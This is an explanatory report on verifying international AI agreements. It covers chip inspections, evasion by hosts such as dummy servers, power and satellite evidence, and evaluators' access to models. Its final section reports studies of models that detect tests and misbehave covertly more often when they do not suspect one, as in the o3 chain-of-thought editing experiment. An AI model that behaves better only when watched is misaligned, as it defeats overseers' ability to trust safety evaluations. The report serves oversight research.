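Let C(N, n) stand for the number of different samples of n chips that she could draw from N. Of those samples, C(N − r, n) contain only genuine chips. Every sample is equally likely, so the chance that she finds nothing wrong is the second number divided by the first. Her chance of detecting the problem is therefore

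P(detect) = 1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

When the sample is small compared with the site, each pick has about the same chance of being genuine, 1 − r/N, and the simpler calculation used earlier for incident reports is accurate enough:

P(detect) ≈ 1 − (1 − r/N)^n

Suppose 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, or 1 per cent, are missing. An inspector who checks a random sample of 300 has a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, she needs to check about 3,000 for the same probability. The size of the site makes little difference, so a sample of 300 would also be enough to detect a 1 per cent loss from a million chips with about the same probability.

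Chips often sit in servers of eight, and a thief would probably take whole servers. The inspector would then learn little more from checking all eight chips in a server than from checking one. She should therefore sample by server, checking one chip in each of about 300 of the site's 12,500 servers. At ten minutes per server, a team of five could finish in about ten hours.

A host might try to avoid detection by taking a few chips from each of many sites. Suppose it has 50 sites of 100,000 chips each and removes 100 from each, which gives it 5,000 chips for a hidden project. If inspectors sample 300 chips at one site, they have only a 26 per cent chance of finding a missing chip. The chance rises to 78 per cent if they sample 300 at each of five sites, and they are almost certain to find one if they do so at all 50.

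All of this depends on the inspector choosing the sample at random. If the host picks it, she will detect nothing unless the sample is larger than the number of genuine chips. In the first example, the host could show her 99,000 chips without revealing that the other 1,000 were gone.

If the host learns early which racks the inspector will check, it can move genuine chips into them, so she should draw her sample from the host's list after she arrives. Checking those racks finds chips that are listed but missing. She should also pick some racks on the floor and look for them on the list, to find chips that the host never declared.

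### Telling a chip from a dummy

If the inspector recognises a fake chip only with probability q, she should replace r/N in the formula with q × r/N. She then needs to sample about 600 chips instead of 300 if q is one half, and no sample is large enough if q is zero.

Prosecutors say smugglers used replica servers to deceive two sets of inspectors in 2025. OBON's servers came from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants sent about $510 million worth to China in a few weeks that spring. To satisfy Supermicro's compliance team, they allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real servers. Fortune (2026) reports that surveillance cameras filmed two people removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the replicas.

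An audit took place in August 2025, according to TechRadar. The US Department of Commerce did its own check in December, and the smugglers allegedly used dummy servers again, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds that a company auditor missed a separate inspection because he was away on entertainment the buyer had paid for. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* reports that a consultant to the company has since pleaded guilty, but much of the story is still alleged.

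If the allegations are true, the sample size hardly mattered, because the real servers were gone. Switching on a single server could have been enough to reveal this. According to TechRadar, the indictment doesn't explain how the physical inspection worked, so it isn't clear whether anyone tried. It may have been difficult, because the servers were in boxes in a warehouse and each real one would have needed about as much power as several homes.

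The test is easier in a working data centre. An inspector could pick a server, disconnect it from the network and have it run a long calculation whose answer she already knows. A dummy would fail, and a weaker chip would take too long. She has to disconnect the server because a dummy could otherwise pass the calculation to a real chip elsewhere.

This would prove the chip works, but the inspector also needs to know that it is the one on the list. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not robust against a determined cheat. A better identifier is a secret key stored inside the chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and she checks the signature without seeing the key. H100s already have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it would withstand a government with physical access to the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could build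 a different chip that passes the same check.

Chips are harder for inspectors to identify than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation that a detector can recognise, often through the wall of a container. Chips have no such signature, and a server emits nothing when it is switched off.

In June 2025 Commerce officials also made an on-site check of Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that they went with Singaporean authorities and interviewed the executive Alice Huang. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the investigation began in 2024, when officials monitoring chip sales noticed suspicious activity. Before the visit, they had also asked Nvidia for its sales records. A criminal investigation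 followed, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. As in Iraq, investigators could compare suppliers' records with the host's account.

### Watching the chips between visits

A chip count is only accurate on the day inspectors make it. A host could borrow chips from another site for the visit and return them afterwards. Inspectors can reduce this risk by counting several sites at once and by leaving behind equipment that shows whether anything has changed.

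Seals are the simplest such equipment. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point to the IAEA's seals, which each have a unique identifier and show clearly if someone has opened them. An inspector could seal a rack, record the seal's number and check the seal on her next visit. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening the rack, and a host could try to forge the seal or get into the rack through the back.

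Maintenance is a bigger problem for seals in data centres than in nuclear stores. Nuclear material can sit untouched for years, but chips break and technicians have to replace them. If one chip in a thousand fails each month, a site with 100,000 chips will need about 100 replacements a month, each a legitimate reason to break a seal. A theft would be easy to hide among these replacements. Seals make more sense on things that technicians rarely open, such as unused network ports and empty halls.

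Inspectors would use cameras to monitor the racks. Most data centres already have cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own. The cameras should point at the chips and cables, to show whether anyone adds, removes or tampers with them. A host can block the view, cut the power or feed in old footage, so inspectors should recount the chips after any unexplained gap in the recording. Someone also has to watch the footage before inspectors accept a count. The video of the hair dryer, for example, would have helped an inspector who saw it in time.

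Inspectors can also monitor the doors. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed to this at certain missile factories under the START treaty, and Scher and Thiergart propose the same for data centres. If every chip has to pass through a monitored entrance, inspectors can keep accounts:

expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures

A site that starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 5,000 and sends away 2,000 should finish with 103,000. If a full count finds 102,400, then 600 are missing. The IAEA does a similar calculation for nuclear material, but a plant that handles powders and liquids can't measure them perfectly, so its accounts rarely balance exactly. Chip accounts should balance exactly because chips can be counted individually. A cheating host would probably focus on the departures, reporting that working chips had broken and been scrapped, so inspectors would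 need to see the broken chips.

Another option is to track the chips. TechRepublic's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* relays a Reuters report that American authorities hid location trackers in some server shipments, usually in the packaging. The trackers help catch unsuspecting smugglers, but a host that knows about them can remove them.

Scher and Thiergart discuss using the chip itself to check its location. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This could show that a chip hasn't been moved to another continent, but it is too imprecise to identify a building. The method fails if the host has extracted the chip's key and can sign replies from somewhere else.

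The inspectors return at short notice to check all of these records against the chips. They bring their last count, the seal numbers, the footage and the accounts, and draw a new random sample. New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 inspections a year, mostly to count warheads and other hardware. Wasil and colleagues see it as a suggestive precedent for data centres.

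### What the chips compute

Even if every chip is genuine and has never left its rack, the host could be using all of them to train a forbidden model. The comparison with nuclear inspection fails here, because uranium for a power station is physically different from uranium for a bomb, while a chip is the same whatever it computes. Diverting plutonium also leaves a gap in the host's accounts, whereas diverting a night of computing doesn't change the number of chips.

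An inspector who found every chip in a Malaysian data centre would still not know who was using them over the internet. This problem already exists in export control. In November 2026 the US government announced a rule to stop companies in China and certain other places from renting large amounts of advanced computing from data centres abroad. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* explains that data centres and chip exporters must now investigate who ultimately owns their customers.

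The host can start by declaring its chips' work to inspectors in a log. The log might list each job, the chips that ran it, the start and finish times, and the code, data and model involved. Inspectors could compare the log with the cloud provider's billing records, which already cover chip-hours, power and network use. The log is easy to falsify if the same company keeps both sets of records.

A stronger check is to re-run part of the training run. The inspector picks a checkpoint at random, loads it on trusted computers, runs the declared code on the declared data, and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If the log covers 10,000 stretches between checkpoints and 1 per cent are false, then by the sampling formula re-running 300 of them gives her about a 95 per cent chance of picking a false one and takes about 3 per cent of the original computing.

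The computers used for this check will hold the developer's code and weights, so both sides must trust them, and no such trusted data centre exists yet. Chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so the inspector has to allow some difference, which a cheat might exploit. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of check is also an open problem.

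Re-running declared jobs shows that they happened, but it doesn't rule out undeclared ones. To do that, inspectors have to account for the site's total computing, and even a small unexplained share can matter. At a site with 100,000 chips, 5 per cent of a month's computing equals 5,000 chips running all month. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months, so a site could pass the check with 5 per cent unexplained and still have room for a project that would worry inspectors. To get the unexplained share below 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the site's computing.

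A host could also exaggerate how long its declared work took. If a job needs 80 hours and the host logs 100, it can use the chips for something else during the other 20. To catch this, inspectors need to know how efficiently the job could have run and how much power it should have drawn. Baker and colleagues list this as another unsolved problem.

Inspectors could limit what the chips can do instead of finding out what they did. Large training runs depend on fast connections between chips far more than everyday use does, so Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

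Limiting the bandwidth between pods might make it impractical to train a model across them while still letting text through. In one common training method, each pod sends the others its proposed corrections to all the model's weights. For a model with 405 billion weights, at 16 bits each, that is about 6.5 trillion bits. A connection of 400 gigabits per second can carry this in 16 seconds, but at 1 megabit per second it would take 75 days, and training needs a great many such exchanges. The slower connection could still carry about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, at about 32 bits each.

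Inspectors could enforce the limit without seeing any code by comparing the cables with the wiring plan, checking the network equipment and pointing cameras at the connections. The host might hide a cable or a radio transmitter, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Researchers might also find ways to train with much less communication. Compressing the exchange a hundredfold would cut it from 75 days to 18 hours, which is slow but conceivable. The limit could also rule out images and video for honest hosts.

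Inspectors could learn more by installing monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which would copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors that would record measurements such as power use. But inspectors would have to protect these devices. The host could tamper with one or run an extra cable that bypasses it, and will also worry that the device is leaking its secrets. To check the devices, both sides could draw some at random from a single batch, take a few apart and install the rest. On later visits, inspectors would check the seals on the devices and trace the cables again.

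Software can already guess from such measurements whether a chip is training a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on hosts that disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart think a host could fool many such methods, for example by slowing training by 20 per cent so that it looks like everyday use. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once while she records the chips' power draw during a permitted job. She would then only need to check that the power draw still matched.

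### Which tools are ready

The main proposals disagree less than their ratings suggest, because they make different assumptions about the host and about politics.

| Tool | Judgement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical count | Scher and Thiergart: high feasibility, under a year | Needs strong political will |
| Hardware inventory for a central body | Krawec: low feasibility for now | No body has the power to demand it |
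| Secure chip identities | Scher and Thiergart: high feasibility, 1–3 years | Existing keys may not be secure enough |
| Cloud billing records | Ansari: deployable now | Miss chips that a company runs itself |
| Recognising training from power and network data | Ansari: deployable now with cooperative hosts | Untested against disguise |
| Secure processors beside the chips | Scher and Thiergart: medium feasibility, 2–5 years | Both sides must trust the design |
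| Meters built into the chips | Ansari: needs research and development | No working prototype |

Scher and Thiergart's conclusions about lists of chips seem to contradict Krawec's because they answer different questions. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and ask whether the technology would limit them. Krawec counts the lack of an inspecting body as an obstacle. Scher and Thiergart also have low confidence in most of their estimates and call their assumptions very optimistic.

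In 2024, Wasil and colleagues judged that the expertise for data centre inspections already existed and that inspectors mainly needed to know which standards to require. But they thought detecting a forbidden training run would probably require chips that log their own activity. An H100 chip counts its operations, but Ansari explains that Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and not to resist tampering.

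Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could get around both the chips' own security features and any attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues say that states can't verify compliance with rules about data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, which both sides have checked and trust, to analyse the results.

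Ansari's timetable for meters inside the chips is longer, at five and a half to eight years. Development would take 18 months to four years, and it would be another four years before enough of the world's chips had the meters. Devices that inspectors can add to existing chips would avoid much of the second wait, which may be why Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. Ansari also warns that a common design will be harder to impose later if more countries learn to make advanced chips, nearly all of which currently come from a few companies.

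All of these are expert judgements about tools that mostly don't exist, and none comes from a trial against a host that was trying to cheat. Scher and Thiergart think limits on the connections between chips might be among the most effective options if governments needed an agreement soon. Such limits require no new chips and no access to code, although inspectors would have to enter the building and keep watching the cables.

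## Evidence the developer does not control

Even if a host stages a convincing visit, evidence from outside the building can reveal a false declaration. If the host declares 20,000 chips and runs 30,000, the difference could show up in the electricity company's meter readings, the chip maker's sales records, bank records of the payments or satellite images. These sources are independent, meaning that the host neither produces nor selects what they contain.

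Suppose, for illustration, that a violator has a 50 per cent chance of fooling any one of four such sources. If the sources are independent, its chance of fooling all four is 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6 per cent. If two of them only repeat the company's press releases, they add no evidence, and the chance rises to 25 per cent.

Baker and colleagues class satellite images, suppliers' information and financial audits as supplementary, because a determined host could evade each one. But evading one can expose the host to another. For example, a host that built a data centre under the sea to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and someone at that company might reveal the project.

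### Photographs from above

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a professional imagery analyst compared satellite images of two very large sites with what companies and officials had said about them. A big data centre usually has a pale, flat-roofed hall, cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. A similar hall with only lorries around it is probably a warehouse. To identify this equipment, the analyst needs images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground or less. Free images with 10-metre pixels can show builders clearing land.

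The first site was at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna Data Centers announced a 100-megawatt facility on 15 October 2024. Khazna said it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirms this. On 21 April 2025 it said that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what look like the steel frames were only nearing completion in August. Khazna had promised to open the facility by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase, which fits the images much better.

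Using free images, an outsider could show that Khazna had probably overstated its progress by about four months. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", and an optimistic press release is very different from a treaty violation. The images were less useful before the announcement. One from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards at Ajman, but nothing to suggest a data centre was coming.

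The second site was Colossus in Memphis, which belonged to xAI (now SpaceXAI). The local utility had published the planned capacity of one substation, 150 megawatts. The analyst saw a second substation of about the same size and inferred that it could also supply 150 megawatts, which roughly matched what the utility later announced.

xAI also generated electricity on site with gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it had permission for 15 temporary ones, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

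The photographs established how many turbines there were, but not how many the law allowed. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* also gives the limit as 15, but attributes the accusation of lawbreaking to the campaigners who obtained the photographs. In the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter*, those campaigners say xAI had no permit for any of the turbines.

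Recent high-resolution satellite images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and clouds can block the view. A host could also hide equipment under a roof. Images are most informative during construction, when the foundations can show where the racks will go. Once the building is finished, an ordinary photograph shows little of what happens inside.

### Heat

Thermal cameras can show whether equipment is running. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that thermal images from Memphis showed more than 30 turbines in operation. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* reports that in January 2026 a drone with a thermal camera filmed xAI running turbines without a permit in Southaven, Mississippi, nearly two weeks after a federal ruling reiterated that the turbines needed one.

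The British company SatVu sells thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. Payload, a space industry news outlet, reports that these images can show when a data centre turns on its air conditioning or when a substation starts to give off heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day, because a data centre's chips rarely stop running.

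SatVu (2025) advertised the method with an image of a bitcoin mine in Texas that it called "near-real-time". The image was probably about two years old. The European Space Agency records that SatVu's first satellite stopped working after a fault in December 2023, and the company did not launch another until March 2026. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reports that the new satellite was returning images by May. An inspecting body that relied on one small company could have waited more than two years for a picture.

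The bitcoin mine example also shows the method's main weakness, that machines other than AI chips can run hot all day. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a host could also hide the heat by building underground or pumping it into a large body of water.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates how much power a data centre can use by counting its cooling equipment, which has to remove nearly all of that power as heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how staff identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate:

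IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power used by the computers and their networks. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

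Staff counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates are less precise. The product specifications suggest that a cooling system's true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had another value for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of it, but staff had tuned the model partly on those same values. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time.

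Misidentifying a fan can produce a much larger error. Epoch AI staff once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of its size. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling, though they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Comparing several sources reduces these errors. For OpenAI's site at Abilene, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Some of these figures came from company statements, so the comparison is a better check on Epoch AI's arithmetic than on the companies.

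The method also works in countries where companies publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The capacity estimate is less certain because Epoch AI has to infer which chips are inside.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The rest may be missing only because staff study the largest sites first and find many of them through the news, but a treaty would need to account for nearly all capacity. Trackers can also disagree about well-known sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expects an Amazon campus in Indiana to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

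### The missing 13 megawatts

A utility's meter measures electricity directly, so it is much more accurate than counting fans. It can also provide frequent readings, if the utility will share them.

Suppose a host declares 20,000 chips, and each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Those chips would draw 28 megawatts. If the meter reads 41 megawatts, 13 are unexplained, which is enough to run about 9,300 more chips.

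The inspector shouldn't accuse the host yet, because the gap could have several innocent explanations.

| Innocent explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The chips use more power than 1.4 kW each | Measure some racks at full load; each chip would need 2.05 kW to explain the whole gap |
| Hot weather made the cooling work harder | Compare readings from a cooler month |
| The site also runs ordinary servers or storage | Count them and check their power ratings |
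| Another tenant or a construction project shares the meter | Trace the cables from the meter |
| Staff were charging batteries or testing new equipment | See whether the load fell afterwards |
| The meter is faulty, or 41 MW was a brief peak | Check a second meter and the month's total |

Several of these explanations could be partly true at once. If each chip uses 1.6 kilowatts and an office block uses another 2 megawatts, the gap shrinks from 13 megawatts to 7, which is still enough to power more than 4,000 chips.

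The 41 is about 1.46 times the expected 28. If it had come from a cooling estimate instead of a meter, error in the estimate could easily explain the whole gap.

A reading of exactly 28 megawatts wouldn't prove the declaration was true, either. The host could switch off 5,000 declared chips and run 5,000 hidden ones. It could also generate its own electricity behind the meter, so the inspector should look for turbines and ask the gas supplier how much it delivered. In an international agreement, the utility might belong to the government under inspection, so its data would not be independent. Wasil and colleagues suggest that other governments could install their own measuring devices or obtain grid data through espionage.

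Electricity data is less useful for finding undeclared sites. AI data centres draw a large, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

### Following the chips and the money

If the 9,300 extra chips exist, sellers' records may show them. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and the companies that build servers. This is practical because there are few such companies. Inspectors can also ask who supplied the cooling units and other specialised parts.

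Sales records show who bought a chip, but the buyer may no longer have it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is far too high to be reassuring.

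Customs records can show a surge of chips into a region with no declared use for them. The records may take weeks or months to reach an inspecting body, and a host could avoid appearing in them by using older chips or making its own. Smugglers can also misdescribe the goods.

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has its own set of records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could probably use billing and hardware data to work out how much computing a customer used and whether it was training a model. The provider can collect this data while the job is running. But without access to the customer's code and data, it can't tell what data the model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A customer could also split its work between providers, so that no single provider sees all of it.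 Some developers are their own cloud provider, and others have close commercial ties to one, so inspectors should check for these relationships before treating the records as independent.

Payments also leave a trace. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, 13 megawatts of data centre capacity costs about $390 million, including about $270 million for servers and networking. An auditor could ask where that money went. Banks can also flag suspicious purchases. Wasil and colleagues describe how one bank's report to the American authorities exposed an international bribery scheme and led them to seize more than $100 million. But this evidence often arrives after the event, and a host can use shell companies. A firm that spends tens of billions of dollars a year could also hide $390 million in a larger project.

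Permits are often the earliest evidence available, because companies usually have to apply before they build. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American application may list how many there are and how much power each produces. Epoch AI has treated backup capacity as a guide to peak demand, but it has become less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than they would need to run at full power. Plans can also change after a company applies, and many governments don't publish permits online. The company writes the application itself, so a permit is only partly independent evidence, though any lie in the application would be a written lie to a regulator.

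### What escapes notice

Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study. Its software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could always find even very large sites without already knowing where to look.

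The draft treaty would monitor clusters as small as about 16 H100s, hundreds of times smaller than the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. If developers can split a training run across many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume, satellites could miss every site.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors can't rule out a host hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an undersea site for 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, but that satellites would probably detect its construction. Disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier, because lorries and workers attract no attention there.

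Neither these sources nor a tour of the building shows which model is on the chips or whether the company has tested it for dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI often can't even establish which company is renting the chips.

### Where to send the inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what countries declare and to plan its visits. An AI inspectorate could do the same, first visiting sites with large discrepancies that it can't explain remotely. An undeclared building with a new substation deserves an early visit, as does a supposedly empty hall that gives off heat.

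In the 41-megawatt example, the inspector should first get the meter's past readings from the utility and the sales records from the suppliers, without alerting the host. She should then arrive at short notice, trace the cables to whatever is using the extra power, and count the chips there. Once she has seen the equipment, she can ask for an explanation and compare it with the records.

Inspectors should also visit some randomly chosen sites that look normal. If they only followed up on discrepancies, a host that learned to keep its power, purchases and permits consistent would never be inspected.

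## Access to models, code and records without exposing secrets

To find out which model a developer's chips are running and how safe it is, an inspector needs access to the model, information about how the company built and tested it, and enough time to use both. Companies limit all three because the same access could help a thief or a competitor.

### What each kind of access can answer

Most outside evaluators get black-box access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers. This is enough to test whether the model will write working attack code when asked, but it is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

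A developer can make black-box access much more useful without revealing the model's inner workings. It can show evaluators the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which helps them tell whether a model couldn't do a task or declined to. It can also give them a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, to show how dangerous the model would be if someone got past its safeguards. Earlier checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared during training.

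Charnock and colleagues use the term grey-box access for a partial view of a model's internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. An evaluator who can see that a dangerous answer has a 1 per cent chance doesn't have to ask the question hundreds of times to find out. The term also covers fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on data the evaluator chooses. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

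White-box access lets evaluators examine everything in a model, including its activations, the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. They can search the activations for signs of deception or for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

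Evaluators also need records, because they can't test a model they don't know exists. Logs of training runs and chip use can reveal models that the company hasn't mentioned. The code shows whether a safeguard works as described. Internal test results show whether the company published only the flattering ones, and release records show whether managers followed their own rules. Incident records show whether a model has misbehaved before and what staff did about it.

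Access to training data helps an evaluator interpret test results. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a specialised graphics language, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that its training data may have included many similar drawings. Likewise, a model that seems to understand a weapon may only have memorised a textbook.

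A company sometimes offers an attestation instead of the records. OpenAI gave METR one stating that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, according to Charnock and colleagues. A false attestation could seriously harm a company if exposed, but the evaluator can't check the attestation without seeing the results.

### How long evaluators get

In a few days, an evaluator can run tests she already has. Several weeks give her time to design new tests for the specific model, fix those that fail and repeat those with unclear results. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

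Developers have usually given much less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects published figures from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the safety reports that developers release with their models.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
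| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

An AI model did the research for this list and miclchen spot-checked it, so it may contain errors. It also leaves out the many releases with no disclosed duration. But SecureBio later had four business days for Astra, which fits the same pattern.

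Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Declining was more informative than reporting that a rushed test had found no problems, which readers might have mistaken for evidence that the model was safe.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

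Under the EU Code, developers should give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that could define it, each matching a standard that the Code mentions.

Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and the ability to switch off safety filters. The evaluator also gets basic information, such as which dangerous topics the training data covered, and has at least 20 business days for the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues equate this with the Code's "best practice" and think it might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.

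AL2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed description of the company's own tests. They equate AL2 with "the state of the art", recommend it for models with a large jump in abilities, and think developers can provide it today. AL3 adds full white-box access, complete internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data and more than 20 business days. It corresponds to the Code's "more innovative" methods and might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

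On time alone, most of the evaluations in the table fall short of AL1.

These levels describe what an evaluator receives, but not how easily a company could fool her. The similarly named AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues address that.

An AAL-1 audit takes from a few weeks to a few months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors test one system through black-box access, read selected documents and interview key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but they can't detect deliberate concealment.

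At AAL-2, auditors spend months at the company and rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They repeat some of its internal tests, compare its release decisions with its policies, and check that the model they are studying is the one in service. Such an audit might cost $1 million or more. It would expose a company that had skipped a promised test or reported only its best results, but not one that had hidden a training run outside the areas the auditors sampled.

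An AAL-3 audit lasts for years. The auditors have white-box access to every model, may examine anything they like, and monitor the company's computing continuously. They should detect most concealment, including any large undisclosed training run, unless the company has compromised the monitoring.

AAL-4 assumes that the host has great resources and is determined to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced visits, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues think this level might be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They estimate that either of the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, but stress that all their cost estimates are very uncertain.

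In January 2026 they judged neither level feasible yet, but thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. The AAL-4 date looks optimistic, because that level relies on hardware that can prove what it has computed, and Harack and colleagues expect that kind of verification to need five years of serious effort.

### Models that recognise a test

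Even an honest company can give evaluators a misleading picture if its model behaves better when it detects a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's organisation AVERI, argues that evaluation awareness makes black-box results unreliable for detecting deception.

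The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of the model o3. When they removed passages that raised the possibility of a test, the model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An evaluator with black-box access couldn't have run this experiment, because she can't edit the model's reasoning partway through.

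Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either, because it may not show that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic searched the activations of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unstated awareness of being tested 6.5 per cent of the time, while the model's written reasoning mentioned a test only 0.8 per cent of the time.

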